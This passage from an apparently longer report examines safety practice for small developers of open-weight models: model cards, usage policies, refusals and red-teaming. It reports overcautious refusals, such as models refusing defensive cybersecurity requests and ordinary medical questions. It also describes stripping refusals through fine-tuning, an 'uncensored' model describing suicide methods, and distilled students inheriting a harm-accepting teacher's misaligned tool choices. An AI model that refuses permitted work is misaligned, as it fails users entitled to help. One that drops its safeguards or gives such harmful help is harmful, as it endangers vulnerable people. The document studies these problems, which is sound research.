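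Researchers also gave some risks too little attention. In a collection of 967 risks from published frameworks, 17% concerned malicious use and only 6% concerned misinformation. The malicious-use figure is closer to that category's share of incidents than the developers' figure was, but the misinformation figure is further from its share.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Popular models have much fuller cards. Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for a card, a licence, an acceptable use policy and words related to safety. They found a card for 99.6% of the models, a stated licence for 85%, safety-specific fields for 75.2% and a usage policy for 21.2%.

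Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would bring the share of models with a usage policy to about 40%. Most of the 500 (61.4%) came with a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which raises doubts about whether a separate usage policy has any legal force.

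According to the same survey, 256 of the models had documentation with at least one keyword from a category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The keyword list for this category includes any word beginning with "capabilit" or "danger", so a model described as having "multilingual capabilities" would count. The figure therefore doesn't show how many developers had considered whether their model could help someone build a weapon. The largest category, information security, with 288 models, has the same problem.

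A more careful keyword search still wouldn't measure quality. Chae and colleagues complain that developers often warn that a model may generate harmful content without describing a test, a failure they observed or the conditions under which the safeguards stop working. Mamirov and colleagues found a similar problem in 100 Hugging Face cards. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture.

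The top 500 is also a poor guide to small developers, since many of its models come from Meta, Google, Alibaba and other large firms. It can still be used to check whether everyone's cards are starting to look like those of the big companies. Chae and colleagues converted the text of each card into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the cards so that similar ones sat close together. Several developers' cards formed distinct clusters, each in its own house style, while the cards of a mixed group of other developers were scattered.

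If smaller developers were converging on the frontier labs' way of writing cards, their cards should have landed near the labs' clusters, or at least near each other. The evidence counts against any general convergence, but it is limited because not all of the other developers are small, a single snapshot can't show whether they are moving closer together, and the method may pick up differences in subject as well as form. The variety of headings also counts against convergence, since Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

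Hugging Face cards, then, are most alike where nobody has written anything. Developers who do write their own mostly go their own way.

A fuller card might at least attract more users, which would give developers a reason to write one regardless of what the labs do. Wu and colleagues compared 66,909 models that had at least two likes and had been on the site for six months. The most-downloaded tenth had a median card length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Longer cards may not be the cause of the extra downloads, because a team with more resources is likely to build a better model and also write more about it. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the number of safety-related words. Popular cards also had more working code examples, so a small developer who wants downloads has more reason to add those than a section on risk.

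*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, a group much larger than the top 500 but smaller than the whole site. The study used a tool to compile each model's public information into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of details such as data, licence and known risks. Only 9.76% of the files included an assessment of safety risks, and 16.74% listed technical limitations. Nearly every file had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text.

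The lowest numbers probably reflect the tool's limits as much as the developers' practices. The tool found no statement of intended use and no ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe when Hugging Face's own guidelines call for information about uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so 9.76% could be too low as well. Comparisons within the data are more reliable, and they show that developers who document one thing tend to document others. Among text-generation models that cited a paper and named a dataset, 26% had a safety assessment, compared with about 5% of those that did neither.

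### A safety card for modified models

Chae and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to publish a separate safety card, much of which would describe how the model was derived. A developer would name the model they started from and any other models that supplied training examples or judged the new model's answers. They would also list each stage of safety training and whether people or an AI system gave the feedback. At present, someone who downloads a model often can't tell whether its refusals came from the person who uploaded it or from a model several steps earlier, and the card would help them find out.

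The developer would then report how the model behaved in tests. The template has rows for direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, pressure that builds over a long conversation, and attempts to get around the safeguards. It also has checklists for medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm, and child safety, as well as questions about how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards. Standard benchmark scores are optional because the researchers consider a model's origins more informative.

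Anyone who modifies a model would have to update or replace its card. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. They would also have to repeat the safety tests after any significant change, and the template recommends at least spot checks after any fine-tuning.

A Hugging Face model card suits a fine-tuner much better than a frontier lab's system card does. It assumes that the developer started with an existing model and can't monitor users. Several of its questions should be easy to answer, since most fine-tuners know which model they started from and what data they added. Fine-tuning software could fill in some of these answers, which would make automatically generated cards more useful than they are now.

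The rest would probably be left unfilled, like the existing risk section. Five out of six developers with such a section leave a simple request for information unanswered, so few seem likely to work through eight sections of tables and checkboxes. Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that the readers of model cards are technically skilled, and that a template should avoid asking for too much. But the readers' skill doesn't help if developers don't fill in the template.

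The ban on word-for-word copying would be easy to evade. A platform could detect exact duplicates, as Rao and colleagues did, but a language model can reword a card in seconds, and ticking a box to say a test was run takes less effort than running it. Scoring safety cards for completeness could also reward copied documentation. In the bill-of-materials study, 269 models shared the highest score, and many were compressed or re-uploaded copies of models from well-known families such as Llama and Gemma. Erfan and colleagues don't establish why, but the uploaders probably kept the original documentation.

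Chae and colleagues suggest badges, outside audits and better visibility for well-documented models. These might work for popular models, whose developers care about their reputation. For other models, a much shorter card would be more likely to work. It would cover only what the developer started from, what they changed and what they tested afterwards.

### Whether the form fits

The 2018 model card addressed the problem of people choosing a model without knowing where or for whom it fails. This can happen with almost any model that strangers download, but it may be more likely with a fine-tuned one, because a model trained for a narrow job is easy to use outside it. For example, if someone fine-tunes a model to summarise hospital notes and tests it only on notes about adults, a children's clinic that downloads it needs to know that. One sentence on the card would be enough to tell them.

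The fine-tuner in this example can write that sentence without a safety team, and may be the only person who can. A basic card therefore suits small developers well, even those who would never have thought to write one without a template. Results for separate groups of patients are harder to provide because they require test data labelled by age, sex or ethnicity, which a small developer may not have or may have no right to use. Some models, such as one that tidies code, may have no relevant groups to compare.

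A frontier lab's system card suits a fine-tuner much less well. The harms it covers can occur with a fine-tuned model, particularly if the original was very capable, but the fine-tuner usually lacks the experts to test for them. It would be more honest to link to the original lab's card and say that nobody has repeated its tests on the new version.

Public scoring may push small developers the other way. Mamirov and colleagues scored documentation on a 100-point scale, and leading labs got about 80% while smaller providers got between 40% and 65%. The scale gives ten points to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks together and three to fairness and bias, which Mitchell's team designed the model card to address. A low score could mean that a small company has hidden something important, or only that it makes a translation model and saw no reason to discuss biological risks.

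Both kinds of card leave out what happens after the download, such as fraud or a lonely teenager using the model as a companion. A developer who uploads weights can at best list expected uses. The 2018 form also has no section for what a modification changed. Like the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire, it works best for a developer who made the whole model. A fine-tuner can fill in all nine sections without mentioning that the new version answers questions the original refused.

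## Refusals and usage policies in open-weight models

A developer who fine-tunes a model and leaves the model card blank may still upload a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, because the original model already refused. Usage policies are almost as easy to copy, since anyone can paste a list of forbidden uses into a licence or a web page. At a frontier lab, though, usage policies and refusals are only two of the safety system's four layers, and downloading a model doesn't provide the other two.

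### The four layers of a misuse policy

The first layer is the written policy, which may set conditions as well as bans. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, sets conditions for high-risk uses and for products that serve children. The second layer is the model's trained refusals. The third is a set of filters, separate programs that check what a user sends and what the model is about to send back, and can block either. The fourth is monitoring, in which the lab checks accounts for signs of abuse and can warn, restrict or ban customers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team of policy experts, engineers, data scientists and threat specialists who work on all four layers.

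Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and about 1,500 successful ones. A company of six couldn't handle that many appeals, though it would also have far fewer users.

Each layer can catch what another misses. Someone who rewords a request fifty times may eventually get past the training, but fifty attempts from one account are easy to notice. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe running into the outer layers by accident while sending 440 unsafe test requests to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned through the company's website. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the requests asked for political persuasion. The fine-tuned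 versions were also less harmful than the original, whereas open-weight models became more harmful after training on the same data. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was adding safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answered, but they couldn't tell which.

A lab cannot add protections to a model or revoke access to it once the model runs on someone else's computer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with the company's open-weight models, warns of this and says that some developers will need to rebuild the protections that surround OpenAI's hosted models. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can also remove the model's refusals.

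| Layer | Frontier lab's hosted model | Fine-tuner who uploads weights | Startup hosting an open-weight model | Company building on a lab's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | Yes | Text only | Yes, if it writes one | The lab's, plus its own |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Inherited, perhaps weakened | Inherited, perhaps weakened | Yes |
| Filters | Yes | No | Only if it adds them | The lab's, plus its own |
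| Monitoring and bans | Yes | No | Only if someone reads the logs | The lab watches the company, which must watch its users |

A startup that hosts its own model could therefore have all four layers, and it can borrow much of what it needs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight model that sorts messages by a policy the developer writes. The model is meant for developers who have too few examples of abuse to train their own filter and can tolerate some delay. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises companies building on Claude to require accounts, attach a scrambled user ID to each request so that Anthropic can trace violations, and suspend repeat offenders. It also suggests limiting users to a fixed set of prompts or documents, which the contract-search startup could do in an afternoon.

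If a startup copies only the text of a frontier lab's usage policy and relies on the refusals already trained into its open-weight model, nobody there will learn of the requests that get through. This is policy–practice decoupling, which the startup could fix, unlike a developer who fine-tunes a model and uploads the weights.

### How refusals spread without a decision

The simplest way for a small developer to acquire refusals is to build on a model that already has them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. Unaffiliated developers accounted for about a third of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Someone who compresses a chat model to run on a laptop passes on its refusals, perhaps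 without ever having seen the model refuse a request.

Models can also learn to refuse from their training data. In early 2023 several teams made open assistants, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, by training Meta's LLaMA model on text from OpenAI's chatbots, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief by fine-tuning models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the best imitation with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

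The crowd workers were mostly responding to style. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Yet when ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. It also adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone, even when its answers were wrong. Training on a narrow task worked much better. The same model scored 27 after training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test.

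The models picked up ChatGPT's safety behaviour along with its style. The more ChatGPT text they learned from, the less toxic their output became on a standard set of provocative prompts, because they learned to abstain as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues counted this as a benefit because a small team doesn't have to pay people to write examples, which is a good argument for copying. However, the test measured offensive language, and a model can learn to avoid that without learning which requests are dangerous.

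### What later work found about distillation

Later experiments suggest that a student model picks up its teacher's general attitude to harm quite reliably. *Imprinting* (2026) trained two small models on answers from two versions of a larger one, the ordinary version and one more willing to accept harm. The students took on their teacher's leaning even after the researchers had filtered and rewritten the answers, and further safety training didn't remove the difference. When the students could choose between tools, the one with the harm-accepting teacher picked the misaligned tool more often under all six kinds of pressure tested. A developer could therefore end up with a less careful model even after checking a borrowed dataset for bad content and finding none.

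Reliable refusals are harder to pass on. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that models became less safe after being trained on another model's safe refusals, which was meant to make them safer. OpenAI's o1-mini, the model that supplied the refusals, had itself failed to resist 3.1% of the attacks. The training may have amplified that small weakness in the new models, or it may have weakened the safety training they already had.

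*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that in one distilled model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the decision to refuse depended on the first sentence of that reasoning. In an OpenAI model used for comparison, the decision developed more gradually. The distilled model may have learned to produce text that looks like deliberation without fully deliberating.

Distillation can also add unwanted refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models that had learned to reason from a stronger model refused 32% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.5% for ordinary chat models. The distilled models also leaked less private information than the others, so the extra caution had some benefit.

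### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to write better code or know more about tax, and aren't trying to change what it refuses. Fraser and colleagues measured how such training affects safety in two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on two harmless sets of about 14,600 questions and answers, with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting values of newly added parameters, and saved 150 versions in all.

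Every combination of model and dataset substantially raised the share of the 440 unsafe requests that the models carried out. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, two versions of Llama that differed only in their random seed carried out 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who tested each version once might conclude that one training method was safer than another when there was no difference.

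The unfamiliar material seems to cause most of the damage. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than when they trained it on answers written by others.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The test counts medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe, so a model can score worse for doing what its developer intended. Also, Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to versions without that training. If they used those versions, some of the rise would come from the models learning to follow instructions. The general finding doesn't depend on this paper, though, because Qi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the same two datasets made a safety-trained Llama chat model more harmful.

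Distillation on harmless tasks also weakens refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that student models from several families got better at following instructions but also complied with harmful ones more often. The prompt template, which marks where the user's words end and the model's begin, weakened refusals further.

In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied a different kind of refusal in distilled models small enough to run on a phone. In the test, a model reads about two people and is asked which of them did something, often without enough information to tell. In those cases the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that names someone may be relying on a stereotype. Rath compared the distilled models with controls trained on the same 51,760 prompts but with answers written by people.

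Before distillation or fine-tuning, Google's Gemma-2-2B declined to name anyone on 77% of the questions that had no answer. Distillation turned 6% to 8% of those refusals into stereotyped answers, after subtracting the changes that occur when the original model is retested. Ordinary fine-tuning turned 3% to 6%. The difference between the two methods is small, and it disappeared for a model whose refusals were already unstable.

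An obvious repair is to add examples of refusing to the training data. Rath tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, making refusals between 1% and 7% of the data, and then gave the student models school science questions that all had answers. When offered the option "Cannot be determined", they chose it 63% to 95% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model. Without that option, most of them answered about as well as before. They had learned to choose the refusal option when it was available, yet they improved on the usual fairness scores. This is a small example of means–ends decoupling, since a developer who made the repair and checked the standard score would think it had worked.

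Even a change of tone can greatly affect how often a model refuses. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 633 of 14,000 medical exam questions. A version trained to sound warmer refused only 50, and a colder version refused 710. In a small Mistral model, warmth training raised refusals from 60 to 91. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I can't", so they might have missed some that a warmer model worded more gently.

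### Models that people have actually uploaded

Models fine-tuned in the laboratory may not resemble those people publish, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models from Hugging Face. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 models that other people had derived from four small base models. They ran a small, varied selection derived from two of those base models on 15 public benchmarks. They favoured models with informative model cards, so the sample probably looks better than the site as a whole.

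| Average change from the original chat model, in points | Llama-3.2-1B family (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B family (4 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 worse | 0.7 better |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 worse | 2.3 worse |
| Accepting harmless requests | 2.6 better | 20.1 worse |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 worse | 9.2 worse |

The Llama models became somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, while the Qwen models mainly became more likely to refuse harmless ones. In both families, the fine-tuned models lost more general ability than safety.

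The averages obscure large differences between models. One of the eight Llama models is Meta's own version from before chat training, not a fine-tune, and excluding it reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points to about 3.1. Among the rest, the largest loss was 14 points, in a model that its developer had trained on a content-safety dataset. A model described on its card as no longer refusing requests lost only 2 points. That may be partly because Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which people who download the model don't have to use.

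Only 147 of the 2,688 derived models (5.5%) had a card that documented a safety aim or measure, based on a language model's classification of the cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety. This figure is too high because it includes cards that mention safety only to announce that the developer has removed the model's refusals.

Han and Takahashi also made a small add-on that strengthens refusals without further training. Developers can derive it once from the original chat model and attach it to any model fine-tuned from it. It raised the safety scores of the Llama models by about 8.5 points on average, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests, though the trade-off was worse for Qwen. Nobody has shown that it withstands a determined attacker, but a fine-tuner working alone could manage an add-on like this.

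### Refusing people with good reasons

A model that refuses too readily fails people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 defensive requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

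The open-weight model in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, refused 6.6% of its requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students who said they were authorised, or were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed such statements from the requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so it may overstate how often today's models would refuse to help a defender.

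The models may have been right not to rely on the claims of authorisation, since attackers make them too and a model has no way to check them. A company that hosts a model can run checks of its own. Anthropic's *Safeguards* pages list a verification programme for cybersecurity work, identity checks and a way to appeal. A fine-tuner who uploads weights can offer none of these and has to choose one level of caution for everybody.

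*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models on eight sets of medical questions. Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of the questions from an American medical licensing exam and 99.4% of a set about diagnosing rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the questions in either set. Of the exam questions Claude Fable 5 refused, 92% covered basic science, compared with 45% of those it answered. This difference may mean that a safeguard against biological weapons also blocks ordinary biology questions, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

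The refusals seem to have come mostly from a filter. Every refusal on the rare-disease questions was a blocked response with no text. In another set, 39 of 305 refusals contained substantial medical reasoning that the system had blocked anyway. This kind of block sits outside the model's weights and leaves little for another model to learn from. Businesses that build on the hosted model do inherit it. A startup making a diagnosis tool for rare diseases would have found its product useless overnight, with no setting it could change to fix the problem.

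Other tests from the same summer found very few medical refusals. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) put 610 mental-health conversations to 20 models. Fable 5 refused three, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and the other models refused none. Claude Opus 5's refusals were mostly in conversations about psychiatric drugs or in the voice of a clinician asking about patient care. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models answered medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, at 0.44%. It refused no questions in English but refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Excessive refusal in medicine looks like a problem with particular topics and filters, so a developer has to test its own questions to find out whether it is affected.

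OpenAI has moved away from the kind of refusal that the early imitators copied. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI used to train its models to judge the request and either comply or decline. This worked badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses. An older model gave full technical details when someone asked neutrally about setting off fireworks at a distance, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious.

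The newer method gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h* during training, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer gets a higher reward if it gives general information or suggests an alternative than if it only apologises. In an experiment where only the safety training differed, the newer method produced safer answers to ambiguous requests than the old one, and did about as well on plainly malicious requests. It also made the model more helpful, though OpenAI ran and graded the comparison itself.

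A lab can change how its model refuses requests in its next release. A small model that learned its refusals from ChatGPT conversations in 2023 keeps the old style until somebody retrains it, and people who have already downloaded it may never get the new version.

### Why a usage policy may not bind anyone

Chae and colleagues explain why many of the usage policies that accompany open-weight models may not be enforceable. One reason is the licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and pass on the material for any purpose. Apache 2.0 also sets out all the conditions for passing it on, and these don't include a separate list of forbidden uses. The standard definition of open source goes further and rules out restrictions on the field in which people use the software. A developer who adds a usage policy to a permissive licence is therefore trying to withdraw some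 of the permission the licence gives.

Large companies also pair permissive licenses with usage policies. OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, and Alibaba does much the same with Qwen. A small developer who copies this arrangement also takes on the conflict between the license and the policy.

Even without a conflict, the terms bind only users who have agreed to them. People usually accept a hosted service's terms when they open an account, but someone can download a model file without accepting anything. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms available only through a link unless the user had notice of them. The licence itself may also be weak because it rests on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify.

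Meta avoids some of these problems by making its usage policy part of the Llama licence. Fine-tuners need to check the base model's licence, because its terms can also apply to the new model. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, carry both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. A fine-tuner who releases a modified Llama under an Apache licence may be granting rights they don't hold.

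Chae and colleagues want licences written for open-weight models that include the usage policy. This would help a developer who had already discovered a violation, but most never will, because better drafting doesn't let them see what people do with the model. A policy may still guide honest users, and a company's lawyers may insist on following it. Like Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign, it may also protect the developer whether or not anyone obeys it.

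### Who should decide what a model refuses

Some developers think refusals don't belong in the weights. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, became known in 2023 for "uncensored" versions of Llama. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind one of them, called Dolphin. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, Hartford said that he didn't oppose alignment (training a model to behave according to chosen values) but that "it belongs in the hands of the service providers". A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then each run the same model under their own rules. He also wrote that a computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does.

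Much of the evidence supports at least the first argument. A service provider knows its users, can keep logs, and can correct a mistake the same day. The company that trained the model can't know whether a question about malware will come from a student learning to defend against it or from a thief. Small developers who host their own products are therefore often better placed to set the rules than the lab whose refusals they inherited.

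But often there is no service provider to add the layer Hartford wanted. The 404 Media reporter, for example, ran Dolphin on a personal computer and asked it about suicide. The model gave a warning and a hotline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted.

Defenders of built-in refusals can argue that refusals still deter people who won't make an effort to get around them. OpenAI warned about "determined attackers", and a person in crisis or a bored fourteen-year-old is seldom one. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly common sense, and none of these studies measured how many people give up after a refusal. Anyone who has heard of uncensored models can also download one as easily as an ordinary model.

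A reasonable compromise is to train the model to refuse requests involving self-harm and the gravest dangers, and let whoever runs the service decide how to handle disputed topics. Cohere's adjustable safety modes are a commercial version of this idea. Dolphin's hotline number suggests that even a model marketed as open can include some protection for users.

### Where the practice fits a small developer

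Frontier labs were worried about models giving expert help to criminals, terrorists or people about to hurt themselves. Almost any general chat model that a small developer releases can cause the same harm. A fine-tune adds very little to that harm if the original model is free to download and the new version refuses the same requests. A fine-tune that has lost its refusals adds more, and one that has also learned specialist chemistry or biology could add a lot.

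An uploader can provide two of the four layers, and only the refusals do much without the uploader present. It therefore makes sense to keep them in a general chat model, which takes no extra work if they survive the training. The uploader can check whether they did by giving the model the same set of harmful requests before and after training, repeating the test several times because Fraser's team found that chance affects the results. Copying a usage policy also takes little effort, but the uploader should check that it agrees with the licence and shouldn't promise to monitor anyone.

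A startup that hosts its model can do better by spending its effort on accounts, logs and a filter for the abuse it actually sees. For the contract-search company, the inherited refusals are mostly irrelevant and occasionally a nuisance. For example, the model may refuse to summarise the evidence for a lawyer defending a client accused of fraud.

Refusals and usage policies do not address harms that involve no bad intent, such as a wrong dose or a made-up contract clause. They also do not address models refusing legitimate questions from professionals. A developer fine-tuning a nursing model can test for both problems by adding a few dozen ordinary questions from nurses to the harmful requests in its safety test, then counting how many of the ordinary questions the model refuses or answers incorrectly.

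## Red-team tests borrowed from larger labs

A startup that has fine-tuned a model can send it a few hundred harmful requests in an afternoon, count the refusals and write in its release notes that it red-teamed the model. A frontier lab may use the same term for six months of work by biologists and security specialists. The term also covers scans that security firms sell and attempts to break into a whole product. These tests cost very different amounts and find different faults, so readers can learn little from "red-teamed" unless they know which test the company ran.

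### From war games to release notes

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency started using red teams in the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and the practice then spread through the security industry. Majumdar and colleagues think the original point was to challenge a plan early, including whether it was a good idea at all. In their view, AI companies lose most of this early challenge when they test only models they have already built.

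Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked mostly for ordinary security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team also began looking for hate speech, advice on self-harm and other harmful content after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

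Governments took up the term next. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it broadly enough to cover security holes, discriminatory answers and risks of misuse. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found the definition too vague to build rules on. They also read the comments that companies and others sent to the US standards agency, and found that even firms experienced in red-teaming AI wanted clearer guidance. A startup could hardly be expected to know what red-teaming required when those firms weren't sure.

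Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". Spelda and Stritecky (2025) went further in *Security practices in AI development*, arguing that safety training and red-teaming made claims about AI safety acceptable to the public and regulators without being able to support them. Even a simple program has more possible paths than anyone can test, and a language model accepts any text, so a model that passes its tests may still fail on requests that weren't tested.

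This is a good argument against guarantees of safety, but even a test that finds only a third of the faults is worth running. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Spelda and Stritecky prefer small models built for narrow jobs, such as LinkedIn's model for matching candidates to vacancies, because developers would have fewer tasks to test. Their reasoning seems right, but they didn't measure whether such models are safer.

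President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. By then, small developers could get red-teaming materials for free. Anthropic, for instance, had released 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises so that others could test their own models. Much of the rest came from universities. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found 107 suitable red-team datasets and code collections online. Academics had made 39 on their own and 34 with companies, while companies had made 19 on their own. A startup that seems to be copying a frontier lab's test may therefore be using one that academics wrote.

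### Four tests with one name

| Test | Cost | What it measures | What it lets a developer conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists probe a dangerous subject | Often months of expert time | Whether skilled people can get dangerous help from the model | Any failure they can repeat is real. Finding none is reassuring only if they would probably have found one |
| Fixed public set of harmful prompts | Free prompts, a few hours of work | How often the model complies with requests like these | An upper limit on the failure rate for similar requests |
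| Automated scan from a vendor | A fee, or staff time if the tool is free | How the model or product responds to the attacks in the scanner | Which of those attacks worked, but little about others |
| Security test of the whole application | Time from skilled testers | Whether someone can make the product leak data or act without permission | Which faults the testers found in the parts they examined |

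Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied lasted six or seven months before release, and none of the six led a company to hold back its model. No company published a full bill, so outsiders don't know exactly what the specialists cost. Crowd workers and conference visitors were cheaper, but they had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to go for whatever harm they could produce fastest.

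When specialists test a model and find no problems, the result is hard to interpret. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Suppose a team would find a problem 90% of the time in a dangerous model and report one 10% of the time in a safe model. One clean exercise then shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. To learn those percentages, a lab has to try the team on a model it knows is dangerous, and Kaur found that labs almost never report doing this.

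Few small developers could pay for such a team, and most may not need one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a cheap question set and bringing in experts only if the model's score suggests it has dangerous knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that a small model may know too little about weapons to be worth testing on the subject. A small model trained on specialist biology would be an exception.

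Public prompt sets are much easier to use. Three well-known ones are AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313). Others cover a single field, and Fraser and colleagues list sets for medical requests and for privacy. A medical startup would probably learn more from a medical set than from a general one. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that running a fixed set isn't red-teaming, because it measures only harms that somebody has already thought of.

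The sets also tend to consist of single messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, most of them academics who make or reuse such sets. Nineteen worked on single exchanges and three on longer conversations.

An automated scan sends many attacks and uses software to judge the replies. Microsoft offers a free tool, PyRIT, for building such tests, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) guides product teams through the available software and datasets. A scan's coverage depends on which list of threats the vendor follows. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared several lists in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* and judged that those from the security organisations MITRE and OWASP cover attacks on AI systems but not harmful content. Cisco sells security products, and its own framework was the only one to get full marks in every row of the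 comparison. Still, the distinction between attacks and harmful content is useful to buyers, who might otherwise assume that a scan for offensive answers also checks for data theft.

Scans can also raise false alarms. If a scanner reports a problem in 90% of unsafe products but also in 85% of safe ones, then by Kaur's formula a clean scan raises the odds that a product is safe by a factor of only 1.5. A customer could ask the vendor to scan one product with a known fault and another without it.

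Testing the whole application is closest to what security red teams did before AI. Testers start with what could go wrong for users, then look for ways to make it happen. In one case, Microsoft's team extracted users' private data by combining several weaknesses. None of these was in the model alone, so testing only the model would have missed the attack.

Such tests take skill, but AI tools now do part of the work. Of the 167 survey respondents in *Beyond Automation* (2026), 95% had used AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in the previous year. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents, which a startup's own engineers probably already have.

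### What 300 refusals prove

A hypothetical startup with eight employees sells small businesses an assistant that reads their incoming email, looks up past orders, and drafts or sends replies. Before a release, an engineer enters 300 requests from a public set of harmful requests, and the assistant refuses every one.

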